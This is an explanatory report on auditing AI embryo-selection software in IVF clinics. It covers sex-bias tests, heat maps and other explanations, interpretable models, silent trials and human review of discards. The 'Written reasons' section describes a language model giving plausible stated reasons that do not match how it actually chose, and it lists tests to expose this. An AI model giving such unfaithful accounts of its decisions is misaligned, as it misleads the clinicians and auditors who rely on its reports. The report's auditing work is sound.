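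Deep learning gives no general protection, since a network can pick up sex from the images. According to Scimex's *Can AI predict an embryo's sex before we can?*, University of Cambridge researchers trained a model on more than 500 embryo videos, and it predicted sex with 61 per cent accuracy once embryos had passed the eight-cell stage. That is only a little better than guessing, but even a weak signal is enough for a score to favour one sex slightly over thousands of choices. Berntsen and colleagues found that the average iDAScore fell steadily as embryos took longer to become blastocysts. If male embryos do develop faster, a score like this would favour them even if the patient's record contained no information about sex.

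### How many selections an auditor needs

The obvious check on a clinic's own records is to count the chosen male embryos and compare the share with 50 per cent. For 80 per cent power to detect a shift from p₀ to p₁, the number of selections needed is approximately

n = [1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

| Male share among chosen embryos, if 50% is expected | Selections needed |
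|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |

A clinic that makes 500 selections a year would need almost ten years to collect the 4,900 selections needed to detect a shift to 52 per cent. A vendor with many client clinics could collect that many in months, so the auditor should ask the vendor for pooled records.

The share of males a system selects should be compared with the share among the eligible embryos, which is often not 50 per cent. *The Effect of Assisted Reproductive Technologies on Human Sex Ratios* (Georgiou, Mizrachi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 51.7 per cent of 5,777 blastocysts at an Australian clinic were male. If the eligible embryos had the same share, a system that chose among them at random would pick males 51.7 per cent of the time. Tested against 50 per cent on 4,900 selections, it would appear biased about two times in three.

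Comparing each chosen embryo with its siblings avoids this mistake. If one of a patient's three eligible embryos is male, it has a one in three chance of being chosen when sex plays no part in the choice. The auditor adds up these probabilities over all patients and compares the total with the number of males chosen. The auditor leaves out patients whose eligible embryos are all of one sex.

This comparison also needs fewer patients. Suppose that every patient has two eligible embryos and that about half of the patients have one of each sex. If the share of males among the selected embryos rises from 50 to 52 per cent, the system is picking the male in 54 per cent of the mixed pairs. Detecting that takes about 1,220 mixed pairs, or some 2,450 patients, half as many as the simple count needs.

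### What a skew can reveal about its cause

Suppose a clinic installs a selection system and the share of boys among its babies rises from 51 to 54 per cent. The system may be responsible, but so may anything else that changed at the same time, such as the method of fertilisation. In ICSI, an embryologist injects a single sperm into each egg, while in conventional IVF the sperm reach the egg on their own. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that 56.6 per cent of babies were boys after conventional IVF and 51.9 per cent after ICSI. A clinic that moved patients from ICSI to conventional IVF in the same year could see more boys with no change in how it chose embryos.

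Confounding occurs when a third factor affects both the system's use and the result. For example, some of a difference in sex ratio may exist before selection because of how the eggs were fertilised. *Changes in sex ratio from fertilization to birth in assisted-reproductive-treatment cycles* reports 1.29 to 1.50 males per female among conventional IVF embryos of four to eight cells, and 1.09 among ICSI embryos. Comparing sibling embryos removes this kind of confounding if the laboratory fertilised all of a patient's eggs in the same way.

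If males are still over-represented among the chosen siblings, the auditor can change only the recorded sex to test whether the merging step uses that field. If the ranking stays the same, the software is probably using a proxy, another input that carries information about sex, such as the trophectoderm grade. The auditor can add the suspected proxy to the simple model and see whether c shrinks. Deleting the sex column from the file would not fix a bias that enters through a proxy.

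A proxy may also have a legitimate use. If male embryos scored higher because they were more likely to become babies, the higher scores would be justified. Georgiou and colleagues found no sign of this among transferred embryos with normal chromosomes, where 37.8 per cent of female embryos and 35.5 per cent of male ones led to a live birth. The difference isn't statistically significant, but 1,232 transfers are too few to rule out a small advantage for either sex. A vendor that defends a male skew as better prediction should still have to show that the chosen male embryos do better.

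None of this shows what anyone intended. A developer who wanted more boys and one who only rewarded fast development could leave the same pattern in the records. A hidden preference for boys at one clinic and for girls at another could also leave no overall skew. To learn about intent, the auditor needs design documents, messages and the history of the code.

Whether a skew is a fault also depends on what the clinic has promised. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine's *Use of reproductive technology for sex selection for nonmedical reasons* (2022) encourages clinics to adopt a policy on whether sex plays a part in choosing an embryo, and says practitioners have no ethical obligation to offer or refuse such selection. Some countries forbid sex selection except for medical reasons. If the clinic has a written policy that sex plays no part, the auditor can test the system against it.

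### What constructed cases miss

Altered records can be unlike anything a real laboratory would produce. If the auditor changes an embryo's recorded sex to female but leaves the Y-chromosome data in the file, the software may reject the record or respond in a way it never would with a real patient's data. Changing a single variant can cause the same problem, because the new variant may not fit with those around it. To avoid this, the auditor can copy a whole stretch of DNA data from a real sibling, or search past cycles for unaltered records of two siblings that differ in sex but are almost identical in everything else the system sees, though such pairs are scarce.

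Changing one field at a time also misses rules that depend on combinations. With 20 yes-or-no fields, there are 20 single changes, 190 pairs of changes and more than a million possible records. Single-field tests run on one clinic's lower-tier records would miss a rule that favours boys only in another clinic's highest payment tier. Testing all pairs is usually practical and would catch some of these rules.

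The hardest omission to correct is a criterion the auditor never thought to vary. A list of every column the merging step receives helps, because the auditor can then vary each one, including those that look irrelevant, such as the file name or the hour of the biopsy. The auditor can also check what the decisions that the simple model predicted worst have in common. If most of them come from one incubator, or from weekends, the next field to vary is the incubator or the day of the week.

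## Judging explanations and the case for a readable model

An auditor can't vary a criterion that nobody has thought of, so auditors naturally ask the vendor what the system responds to. A vendor that won't share the model may instead offer an explanation, such as a photograph with the important regions coloured in, a ranked list of inputs, a study linking the score to familiar signs of healthy development, or a paragraph of reasons. Each of these describes a finished model from outside its calculation and can be wrong, so the auditor should test it like any other claim.

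### Heat maps

A heat map colours an embryo photograph by how much each region contributed to the result, usually from blue for a little to red for a lot. One common method, Grad-CAM, needs access to the network's internals, so the vendor normally has to run it. The later layers of an image network produce a set of coarse grids, each of which responds to some pattern in the picture. The software calculates how much the score would rise if the values in each grid rose slightly, and uses the answers as weights. It then adds up the weighted grids and sets any negative values to zero:

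heat map = max(0, a₁G₁ + a₂G₂ + … + aₙGₙ)

Here each G is a grid and each a is its weight. For a picture 224 pixels wide, ResNet-34, a widely used image network, ends with grids of 7 by 7 squares. Each square covers 32 by 32 pixels, so the map can separate the embryo from the dish but can't pick out one cell in a blastocyst's thin outer layer.

Another method, LIME, needs only black-box access, so the auditor can run it without the vendor's help. The software divides the picture into patches, hides a random selection of them and records the AI system's output. After many repetitions, it fits a weighted sum that predicts the output based on which patches were visible, and highlights the patches with the largest weights. Because the selection is random, a second run may highlight different patches.

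To test either kind of map, the auditor hides the highlighted region, scores the picture again, and then does the same with an equally large region elsewhere on the embryo. Suppose hiding the red region lowers embryo B's score from 8.1 to 5.0, while hiding the other region lowers it only to 7.8. The red region then matters more to the score than the other one. If the score falls to about 7.8 in both cases, the map hasn't singled out a region that matters. The auditor should repeat this on many embryos, because even if the highlighted region were no more important than the other, hiding it would change the score more in about half of them. In a test of 100 embryos, there would be about a 3 per cent chance of this happening in 60 or more.

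A grey square over part of an embryo is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may change because of the square itself rather than the part it hides. The auditor can instead blur the region or fill it with texture from the same picture, and should distrust a result that depends on the filling. A further test requires the vendor to replace the network's weights with random numbers and redraw the map of which regions affect the score. If the map hardly changes, it reflects outlines in the photograph and gives no information about the trained model.

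Even a map that passes these tests shows only where the model found its information. The trophectoderm would appear red whether the model assessed the cells there or measured how sharply the microscope was focused.

Heat maps can also make a model seem credible when its accuracy is in doubt. *Interpretation of Deep Learning Model in Embryo Selection for In Vitro Fertilization* (Kodali, Tatavarty and colleagues, 2025) presents LIME as a way to make such models "more transparent and reliable". The paper's network sorts embryos into good and poor, with a reported accuracy of 97.7 per cent. The dataset had 98 photographs, half of each class, plus 1,372 rotated or mirrored copies. In each class, 588 images were used for training and 147 for testing. If every photograph produced 14 copies, each embryo accounts for 15 images. Neither 588 nor 147 is a multiple of 15, so at least one embryo in each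 class must have had images in both the training and test sets. The network may therefore have scored well partly by recognising embryos from its training data, and a heat map wouldn't reveal that.

### Good maps with wrong answers

In *Investigating discrepancies in accuracy, agreement and interpretability for single-frame embryo classification tasks* (2026), Kakulavarapu, Delbarre and colleagues studied heat maps on a task with known answers. Three embryologists and two networks, ResNet-34 and VGG16, named the developmental stage shown in 245 images of 31 embryos from a clinic in Oslo. The embryologists were right 89.9 per cent of the time, ResNet-34 78.8 per cent and VGG16 74.3 per cent.

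The embryologists then rated the networks' Grad-CAM maps without knowing which stage the network had predicted. They rated a map "good" if its red areas lay on biologically relevant structures. By this standard, 89 per cent of ResNet-34's maps and 59 per cent of VGG16's were good. The ratings did not reliably indicate whether the network's prediction was correct.

| Network and stage | Maps rated good | Stage named correctly |
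|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, five cells | 100% | 43% |
| ResNet-34, blastocyst | 91% | 100% |
| VGG16, morula (a ball of cells, before the blastocyst) | 20% | 94% |
| VGG16, blastocyst | 90% | 100% |

At the five-cell stage, every ResNet-34 map highlighted relevant structures, but the network misidentified the stage more than half the time. At the morula stage, VGG16 was nearly always right, although most of its maps highlighted irrelevant areas. An embryologist who used the maps to judge the answers would have accepted many of ResNet-34's mistakes at the five-cell stage and doubted most of VGG16's correct answers at the morula stage.

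Kakulavarapu and colleagues also compared Grad-CAM with LIME on the same images. They divided the area that both methods highlighted by the area that either highlighted, and got about 27 per cent for ResNet-34 and 25 per cent for VGG16. Two randomly placed patches would also score about 25 per cent if each covered 40 per cent of the picture, so the auditor needs to know the size of the highlighted areas before interpreting such a figure. For images of morulas, the typical overlap with VGG16 was zero. If two methods highlight different regions for the same answer, at least one of them explains it incompletely.

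The study's agreement figures need similar care. The researchers used weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. VGG16 scored 0.94 against the correct answers despite getting a quarter of its own answers wrong. The penalty for each error is the square of the number of stages between the two answers, so confusing neighbouring stages carries a penalty of 1, while calling a two-cell embryo a blastocyst carries a penalty of 36. Within single stages, the two networks agreed with each other much less than the embryologists did. An auditor who receives a high kappa should ask for the full table of right and wrong answers.

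With about 30 images per stage, the individual percentages are imprecise. Naming a stage is also a different task from choosing an embryo, and the study did not test any commercial image score. The study is still good evidence that an expert's approval of a heat map can't replace a test of accuracy. For a score that predicts implantation, the problem is probably harder to notice, because nobody can see from the photograph that the score is wrong.

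### Rankings of inputs

For a model that takes a table of data, such as the merging step, the vendor may offer a ranking of the inputs by importance. One way to rank them is to shuffle the values in one column at a time among patients and measure how much the model's accuracy falls. Another is to calculate each input's Shapley value, by adding the inputs one at a time in many different orders and averaging how much that input changes the result.

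These lists can be correct and still mislead. The mother's age may rank first, though it can't affect the order of her embryos. Inputs that carry the same information can also mask each other's importance. If the file contains both the hour at which a blastocyst fully expanded and the day of its biopsy, shuffling one column leaves the other intact, so both may look unimportant even when the model depends heavily on developmental speed.

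The auditor can test the vendor's ranked list of inputs on one patient's cohort at a time, by changing each input and counting how often a different embryo comes first. Inputs that carry similar information should be changed together. If the vendor ranks disease risk first but changing it rarely alters the order of the embryos, the list doesn't describe how the system chooses between siblings. A plain weighted sum doesn't need such a list, because the weights already show what each input adds.

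### Correlations with known signs of development

*Correlation between artificial intelligence-based IDAScore and embryo morphokinetic parameters* (He, Ke and colleagues, 2026) compares the second version of iDAScore with the timing of cell divisions to explain the score. The study used records of 210 blastocysts from a hospital in Guangdong, China. All had received the same high grade by eye, which makes it easier to see what the score adds to the grade.

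Blastocysts with higher scores had developed faster. Those scoring 7.8 or more reached full expansion after 98.1 hours on average, and the rest after 103.5. Each extra hour lowered the odds of being in the high-scoring group by 22 per cent. The pattern was similar in a separate group of 102 three-day-old embryos, where the higher-scoring group took 11.0 hours to go from two cells to three and the lower-scoring group took 11.9. He et al. conclude that this gives a "scientific basis and theoretical explanation" for using the score.

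The finding makes the score more plausible, because embryologists already associate fast development with implantation. But the study leaves much of the score unexplained. If scores and times both follow bell curves, the two groups' averages imply a correlation of about −0.64, so time to full expansion would account for roughly 40 per cent of the variation in score. Trophectoderm grade explains some of the rest. A score that combined developmental speed with image brightness could have shown the same correlation. Since all the pictures came from one clinic and one model of incubator, the study couldn't have shown whether the score depends on the clinic or the incubator model.

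It also can't identify which timing the network uses. Six timings differed between the day-3 groups, and a statistical procedure for selecting the best predictors kept only one, the interval from two cells to three. The timings are correlated, because an embryo that is late to three cells tends to be late to four and five, so the procedure could easily have kept a different one in another sample. He and colleagues say that earlier studies disagree about which timings matter.

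A clear link with timing also doesn't guarantee an equally clear link with pregnancy. Among the blastocysts, 74.1 per cent of high-scoring and 66.3 per cent of lower-scoring embryos led to a clinical pregnancy, a difference that was not statistically significant. The day-3 difference was larger, at 57.3 against 33.3 per cent, but the lower-scoring group had only 27 patients. The paper describes both splits as median splits, which doesn't fit day-3 groups of 27 and 75, so an auditor should ask how the researchers chose the cut-off.

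The developers report similar correlations. Berntsen and colleagues found that the first version gave low scores to embryos in which one cell had divided directly into three, although nobody had trained it on that feature. Lassen and colleagues compared the second version's predicted implantation rates with the observed rates at different division times. To cover embryos that divided unusually slowly or quickly, they included discarded ones and assumed that none would have implanted. The agreement at those extremes therefore partly reflects the model's low scores for embryos that embryologists discard.

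An auditor can test whether development speed affects the score, rather than just correlating with it, by editing the time-lapse sequence. Removing five hourly frames before a blastocyst expands, and adding five later ones, makes it appear to expand five hours sooner. If the system rewards speed, the score should rise. The auditor can also predict each embryo's score from its timings and grade, then check whether the prediction errors differ by incubator, clinic or month. If one incubator's embryos consistently score higher than their development predicts, something else is affecting the score.

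A list of inputs can rule out some causes more firmly. According to *Towards Automation in IVF*, the first version of iDAScore takes 128 hourly images and no patient data or timing measurements. It therefore can't use the mother's recorded age, though it could still pick up signs of her age from the images.

### Written reasons

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, could do the merging and give its reasons in words. For the invented patient, it might write that it recommends D because both eligible embryos have normal chromosomes and D has the lower disease risk. This explanation is another output of the same network, even though it reads like a record of the decision. If the model writes its reasons after choosing, it produces text that fits the choice. If it writes them first, they can influence the choice, because the model uses each word it has written as input for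 the next. But most of the calculation never appears in words, and training a model to produce useful or convincing answers doesn't ensure that its stated reasons match that calculation.

Suppose the model tends to choose whichever embryo comes first in the file, and D happens to come first. It could still cite disease risk, which is true of D and sounds sensible. The auditor can test the stated reason in several ways:

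- Put B first and change nothing else. If the choice moves to B, position mattered and the written reasons left it out.
- Give D the same disease risk as B. If the model still chooses D and cites a different advantage, the original reason wasn't necessary to the choice.
- In a new session, tell the model that it chose B and ask why. If it defends B just as fluently, its ability to defend D was weak evidence.
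- Where the software allows it, edit the written reasoning before the model reaches its answer. If the text now says that D has the higher risk and the model still chooses D, the answer didn't depend on that part of the text.

Language models often give different answers to the same question, so the auditor should run each version many times and compare how often it chooses each embryo.

A clinic that uses a language model should repeat these tests after every update, because the new version's reasons may be less reliable than the old one's. The auditor can still use written reasons to help decide which inputs to vary. For a record of the decision, the auditor should ask for a log of the inputs, the software version and each rule the system applied.

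### The argument for readable models

An alternative is to use an interpretable model, which is one whose whole calculation a person can follow. The calculation is itself the explanation, so the two can't diverge. A hypothetical model for blastocysts might give 2 points for reaching five cells within 50 hours, 3 for full expansion within 100 hours and 2 for a top-grade trophectoderm. An embryologist who disagrees with a score of 4 can see that the embryo didn't get the 3 points for full expansion and check that against the video.

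In *Interpretable, not black-box, artificial intelligence should be used for embryo selection*, Afnan, Rudin and colleagues (2021) argue for readable models. He and colleagues cite the paper on iDAScore's lack of transparency. When it was written, no published trial had shown that AI selection was clinically effective. Afnan and colleagues argue that an opaque model leaves nobody clearly responsible for a poor choice and makes care more paternalistic, because parents have to accept a ranking without reasons they can weigh against their own values. They want even readable models tested in randomised trials before clinics adopt them, along with long-term follow-up of the children, regulatory oversight, and public data and code so that others can repeat the work.

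The case for readable models is strongest if they are also about as accurate as opaque ones. The review *A brief history of artificial intelligence embryo selection* says that recent evidence shows opaque models choosing embryos less well than more interpretable ones. Berntsen and colleagues report the opposite for the first version of iDAScore, which outperformed KIDScore D5, a model based on division times. Neither claim settles the matter. Tests on records of past transfers tend to favour a new method over one that clinics already use to choose embryos, and Berntsen and colleagues were testing their own model.

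### The argument for testing outcomes instead

*Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) discusses an older demand that medical software justify its advice from causal knowledge and the principles of the field. London objects that medicine often lacks that knowledge. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without fully understanding why it works. They rely on trials showing that patients benefit. A plausible mechanism can't replace a trial, because medicine has also adopted harmful treatments when the theory behind them sounded right.

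Opacity is still a drawback. The abstract of *Artificial Intelligence and Black‐Box Medical Decisions* acknowledges that the most powerful methods often gain accuracy by giving up access to "the knowledge within the machine". But insisting on reasons can also do harm if it leads doctors to reject a better predictor in favour of their own judgement. London writes in a companion essay, *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, that professionals routinely overestimate their ability at predictive tasks and undervalue statistical methods that often do better.

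Ghassemi and colleagues (2021) add that current explanation methods can give false comfort because they can't reliably explain a decision about an individual patient. They argue that thorough validation is a better safeguard. Kakulavarapu and colleagues' five-cell result is a good example of such false comfort. Ghassemi and colleagues' objection applies to explanations added to an opaque model and has much less force against a readable model, which needs none. A person could therefore accept all their criticism of heat maps and still agree with Afnan.

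### What divides them

One disagreement is about how much accuracy a readable model gives up and whether a small loss matters. Some later defenders of interpretability accept the loss, arguing that a less accurate model can lead to better results for patients because those results depend on what clinicians do with the output.

Suppose an opaque model picks the better of two embryos 70 per cent of the time and a readable one 68 per cent. A wrongly recorded fertilisation time reduces either model's rate to 50 per cent, but an embryologist using the readable model notices the odd value and corrects it. If one file in ten has this fault, the opaque model's overall rate falls to 68 per cent and the two are equal. The readable model does better only if such faults are more common or the accuracy gap is smaller. The gap may well be small in embryo selection. In its randomised trial, iDAScore showed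 no advantage over a written grading scheme that embryologists could read, although the trial was too small to rule out an advantage.

The other disagreement is about what outcome tests can detect. A trial of a painkiller can measure both the relief and most of the common side effects within weeks. An embryo trial can measure pregnancies almost as quickly, but detecting some of the harms that worry Afnan and colleagues would take far larger studies or decades of follow-up. To detect a rise in the share of boys from 51 to 54 per cent with 80 per cent power, a trial would need about 4,300 births in each arm, or nearly 11,000 women per arm at the iDAScore trial's live-birth rate of about 40 per cent. To detect a doubling in the rate of a childhood illness that affects 1 child in 1,000, researchers would need to follow about 23,500 children in each arm.

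For embryo selection, the comparison with aspirin counts against London's conclusion. Outcome tests justify using a treatment nobody understands when they can detect the important harms, and here they can detect only some. A readable model wouldn't reveal every harm either. Anyone reading the invented points system can see that it rewards fast development, which should prompt someone to check whether it favours male embryos. But only long-term follow-up could show whether fast-developing embryos become less healthy adults.

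A readable model can support the claim that nothing outside its formula affects the ranking, which no number of queries can prove. If the formula has no term for sex or clinic, neither can affect the score directly, but either could still affect it through the measurements. For instance, a neural network might read the division times from the video and make larger errors with one clinic's incubator. Those errors are easier to check for than errors in an opaque final score, because an embryologist can compare each reported time with the video.

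### When to ask for a readable model

The auditor should ask for a readable model when the available outcome tests could miss a serious fault, unless the vendor shows that using a readable model would harm patients more than it protects them. The vendor should have to measure that harm by comparing both models on the same patients' embryos, preferably in a trial. A general claim that deep networks are more accurate isn't enough.

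The merging step should be readable in almost every case, because it has few inputs, a neural network has no obvious advantage, and an undisclosed preference could do lasting harm. A polygenic score is already a weighted sum, so the auditor needs only the weights and the method for converting the score to a risk. Any rule that discards embryos should also be readable, because auditors can't detect its mistakes from outcome data.

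An opaque image score is easier to accept if it only changes the order in which a patient uses her embryos. The vendor should have evidence from randomised trials for the current version, and the score should pass the tests for sex, clinic and repeatability. If the vendor asks the clinic to discard embryos below a certain score, the auditor should ask for a readable rule or advise the clinic to keep the embryos.

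## Supervising the system in daily use

Tests before purchase can't show how a selection system will behave in a particular clinic, or in the same clinic two years later, because cameras, patients and software versions change. A clinic should therefore introduce the system in stages, limit what it can do without a person, and keep checking the results. The auditor has to find out whether these arrangements would reveal a serious fault in time, and whether staff follow them.

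### From silent running to routine use

During silent running, the clinic records the system's scores on live cases but hides them from the people who decide. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants. Its AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 on live cases, which is no better than chance. The researchers found that the image format had changed, and that the live cases differed in the infants' ages and in which kidney was blocked. After they corrected these problems, the AUC was 0.85 to 0.91 in two further silent datasets. An embryo model could fail in the same way after a camera upgrade.

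There is no agreed method for silent trials. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 of them among 891 articles, and no formal guidelines. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, a project called CANAIRI is writing guidelines, and its leader wants silent trials to become mandatory. In *Artificial intelligence in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) call the lack of evidence from the places where systems will be used a major gap. London also defends opaque models on the basis of outcome tests.

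In an embryo clinic, a few weeks of silent running would show how often the system rejects a usable photograph, loses a record or scores one incubator's embryos higher than another's. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* adds checks on each patient group and stress tests with abnormal images before the next stage. Chromosome results also arrive early and are an example of what *AI as an intervention* calls a proximal outcome, one that comes before the outcome of interest and correlates with it.

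Pregnancy results take longer to accumulate. A clinic with 400 transfers a year collects about 200 results in six months. If the score's true AUC among transferred embryos is 0.65, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.57 to 0.73. That interval is narrow enough to detect a collapse like the kidney model's, but not a fall to 0.60. Silent running also can't show whether the score improves care, because nobody is using it.

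In the second stage, the embryologist examines the embryos, saves a choice and only then sees the scores. They can keep or change the choice and record a reason either way. In routine use, the scores appear alongside the photographs from the start, except in a random sample of cases.

The clinic has to set its own criteria for each step and write them down before the stage begins. The figures below are examples for a clinic with 400 transfers a year.

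| Stage | Criterion for moving on | Reason to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | 200 transfers with known results; an AUC whose confidence interval excludes 0.5; scores for 99% of usable files; no unexplained gap between incubators | A new software version or camera restarts the count |
| Advice after a recorded choice | Six months of complete logs; reviewers catch 90% of planted faults; pregnancies within the expected range | An unexplained shift in scores, or a serious incident, returns the system to silent running |
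| Routine use, with the choice still recorded first in one case in five | None, but the checks continue | A new version returns it to silent running; reviewers who miss planted faults return it to the second stage |

If a clinic transfers only chromosomally normal embryos, the score may never meet the AUC criterion, and the clinic would then have no good reason to show it to staff.

Any senior embryologist should be able to turn off the system's scores immediately, but turning them back on should require the laboratory director's approval. While the scores are off, embryologists can grade embryos by eye, which no trial has shown to give worse results.

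### Decisions that need a named person

The software may rank embryos, suggest tests and flag problems, but no embryo should be discarded or released for transfer until a named person has examined the underlying record as well as the score and approved the decision. *Novel embryo selection strategies* points out that even a test that never touches the embryo can do harm overall if clinics discard embryos because of it.

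Webb, Whittaker and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten fertility professionals and regulators and ten patients in Australia for *Two sides of the same algorithm*. Both groups worried that software would lead clinics to discard viable embryos. One professional considered this worse than transferring the wrong embryo first.

A written policy offers little protection if the software's user account can change an embryo's status. The clinic should remove that permission, so that only a person who has logged in can order an embryo discarded. The auditor can check this by having the software try to discard a fictitious embryo.

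Uncertain embryos should stay frozen. The clinic needs to define "uncertain" in advance, for example to cover embryos with a failed test, conflicting results, a doubtful label or a photograph outside the range the model was built for. The default for an uncertain blastocyst is to freeze it, because a developing embryo can't wait in the incubator while a committee decides. The patient pays for extra storage but keeps the embryo. The invented patient's embryo E has no genetic results, so it would stay in the freezer until it has a second biopsy or she and her doctor decide what to do.

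Koplin, Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Ethics of artificial intelligence in embryo assessment*, see a problem with relying on a named person. If software consistently outperforms embryologists, they may have a duty to defer to it, as they would to a more reliable colleague. The software, though called a decision aid, would then effectively make the decisions, and it would be unfair to blame the embryologist for its mistakes.

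No image score has met that condition yet, because the iDAScore trial failed to show that the software was even as good as standard grading. The condition is almost impossible to meet for discards because the outcomes are missing. A person who approves a discard therefore can't reasonably claim a duty to defer. Responsibility for ranking errors is less settled. Most of the professionals Webb and colleagues interviewed held the clinic accountable, while patients were split between the clinic and the manufacturer.

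### Whether human review adds safety

A reviewer protects patients only by noticing mistakes, and automation bias makes reviewers less likely to notice them. Two studies measured what embryologists do when they see a score.

*Can artificial intelligence guided feedback improve embryologists' selection of euploid embryos* (Palmer, Chavez-Badiola and colleagues, 2025) tested ERICA, software that ranks blastocysts from a single photograph. Nineteen embryologists each worked through 20 to 150 simulated cycles, 2,384 in total. Each cycle showed two to five day-5 embryos with known chromosome results. The embryos were drawn from a database, so they generally weren't siblings. In each cycle, the embryologists picked the embryo they thought most likely to be chromosomally normal, saw ERICA's rating of each one, and then chose an embryo to transfer.

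On the first attempt, ERICA picked a normal embryo 52 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for the embryologists and 40 per cent for random selection. ERICA's lead over the embryologists was statistically significant (p = 0.002), but it ranked only 150 cycles, so a three-percentage-point lead amounts to four or five cycles. The number of attempts needed to reach a normal embryo did not differ significantly.

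Many embryologists changed their choice after seeing the ratings, and Palmer and colleagues report no significant change for better or worse. However, the tests they report compare junior, intermediate and experienced embryologists with one another (p = 0.59 for changes that helped and p = 0.67 for changes that hurt), so the results would also be non-significant if all three groups had improved equally. To measure the net effect, the researchers would need to compare each embryologist's first and final choices on the same cycles. The gain is unlikely to have been large, since an embryologist of average skill who always followed ERICA would have improved by only about three points. Six of the paper's eight authors have stakes in IVF technology companies.

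In *Evaluation of the Clinical Efficacy and Trust in AI-Assisted Embryo Ranking*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) found that embryologists ranked embryos clearly better when they could see a model's scores. They asked 61 embryologists from 12 clinics to answer 90 questions. Each question showed four day-5 embryos, only one of which had led to a pregnancy, so guessing would score 25 per cent. The embryologists ranked the embryos unaided, then again with the model's scores displayed.

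| | Correct first choice, unaided | Correct first choice, with scores |
|---|---|---|
| 31 junior embryologists | 37% | 52% |
| 30 senior embryologists | 40% | 50% |
| All embryologists | 38% | 50% |
| Model alone | 66% | |

The second round immediately followed the first, and no control group answered the questions twice without the scores. Some answers would have changed anyway, since embryologists who had taken the unaided survey a month earlier changed about a quarter of their answers the second time. Still, a second look alone seems unlikely to produce a 12-point gain.

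The model's score of 66 per cent may overstate how well it judges embryos. It had trained on other images from the same seven clinics, and magnification and colour varied between clinics. Kim and colleagues matched the embryos in each question by the woman's age group, and usually by developmental stage, but don't mention matching them by clinic. The model could therefore have answered some questions correctly by recognising images from the more successful clinics. Several of the researchers work for Kai Health, which developed the model.

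The two results are compatible, because ERICA was barely better than the embryologists, while Kim and colleagues' model was much better on its test. Neither study shows that review makes selection safer. In the survey, embryologists who saw the model's scores did 16 points worse than the model alone, so they changed more of its answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

Suppose a share e of the software's recommendations are wrong. The reviewer corrects a share c of those and spoils a share s of the right ones. Review raises accuracy only if

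e × c > (1 − e) × s

If the software is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, a reviewer who catches every mistake but wrongly overrides 3 per cent of its correct decisions lowers accuracy. But preventing a wrongful discard matters far more than the order in which two similar embryos are ranked, so any reviewer should be able to halt a discard without proving the software wrong.

Both studies also used valid photographs with the right scores attached. A reviewer is probably most useful when something has gone wrong with the file. The auditor can test this by planting 60 faults, such as a score attached to the wrong embryo, with the safeguards described earlier for disguised cases. In a random half of these cases, the reviewer sees the scores before choosing, and in the other half the reviewer must save a choice before seeing them. If reviewers catch 18 of 30 faults in the first group and 27 of 30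 in the second, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the clinic should keep the choice-first rule for every case.

The auditor should decide in advance how to measure success. Strong, Rogers and colleagues reviewed 140 studies in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* and found that researchers defined effectiveness inconsistently. For embryo selection, two figures are enough to start with: the share of planted faults reviewers catch and the share of sound recommendations they make worse.

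Reviewers also need to keep up their skills. Koplin and colleagues warn that embryologists who come to rely on software may lose the ability to check it. The choice-first sample in routine use gives reviewers regular practice, and a drop in their accuracy on it would show that their skills were declining.

### Agreement after seeing the answer

A vendor's claim that embryologists agree with its software 90 per cent of the time means little if they saw the software's answer first.

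Suppose an embryologist and a model each pick the better of two embryos 60 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree in 52 per cent of cases and be right in 69 per cent of those. If the embryologist instead sees the model's choice first and simply adopts it in 80 per cent of cases, they will agree 90 per cent of the time, but an agreed choice will be right only 61 per cent of the time, hardly better than the model alone.

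Kim and colleagues' survey shows the same problem in real data. Agreement among the embryologists rose from 0.39 to 0.52 on the kappa scale after they saw the scores. Kim and colleagues present this as a benefit, but a shared hint tends to bring people's answers together whether or not it is correct, so only choices saved before the scores appear count as independent evidence.

### Five routine checks

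*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found little direct evidence of how healthcare organisations monitor, adapt and retire AI models in practice. The procedure below therefore starts from the ways an embryo-selection system can fail.

1. Lock the version. The vendor should not be able to change the software without the clinic's agreement. After an update, the clinic reruns its fixed set of cases and returns to silent running. Regulators have separate rules on software changes.
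2. Check the inputs. Every day, software compares the brightness, focus and format of new images with those from the silent period, and counts missing fields. One professional told Webb and colleagues that a badly set-up dish could lead staff "very astray" if they didn't know that it affected the score.
3. Keep an override log. Each entry holds the software version, all the sibling embryos' scores, the first and final choices, the person's name and the reason. If overrides almost disappear, staff may have stopped reviewing. A sudden rise may mean that the scores have stopped making sense.
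4. Chart the outcomes for each clinic, software version and patient group, including age bands and patients whose embryos had chromosome tests.
5. Review incidents. Staff save the files and logs, stop any pending discards, and look for other patients whose embryos went through the same incubator, batch or software version. The clinic then tells the affected patients and the vendor, and decides whether to go back a stage.

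These charts leave out discarded embryos. To cover them, a second embryologist can examine a random sample of proposed discards without seeing the score or the first embryologist's decision. Embryos on which the two disagree could stay frozen, although disagreement wouldn't prove that they were viable.

### How long a fall in pregnancies takes to show

A clinic that expects 48 per cent of its transfers to lead to a pregnancy won't get exactly 48 per cent each year. The standard error measures the usual size of the chance variation. For n transfers and an expected rate p, it is

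√(p(1 − p)/n)

With 400 transfers, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points. A common rule is to investigate when a result falls two standard errors below the expected rate.

| Transfers | Time | Standard error (percentage points) | A fall of 5 points, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | One clinic, three months | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 400 | One clinic, one year | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 800 | One clinic, two years | 1.8 | 2.8 |
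| 4,000 | Ten clinics, one year | 0.8 | 6.3 |

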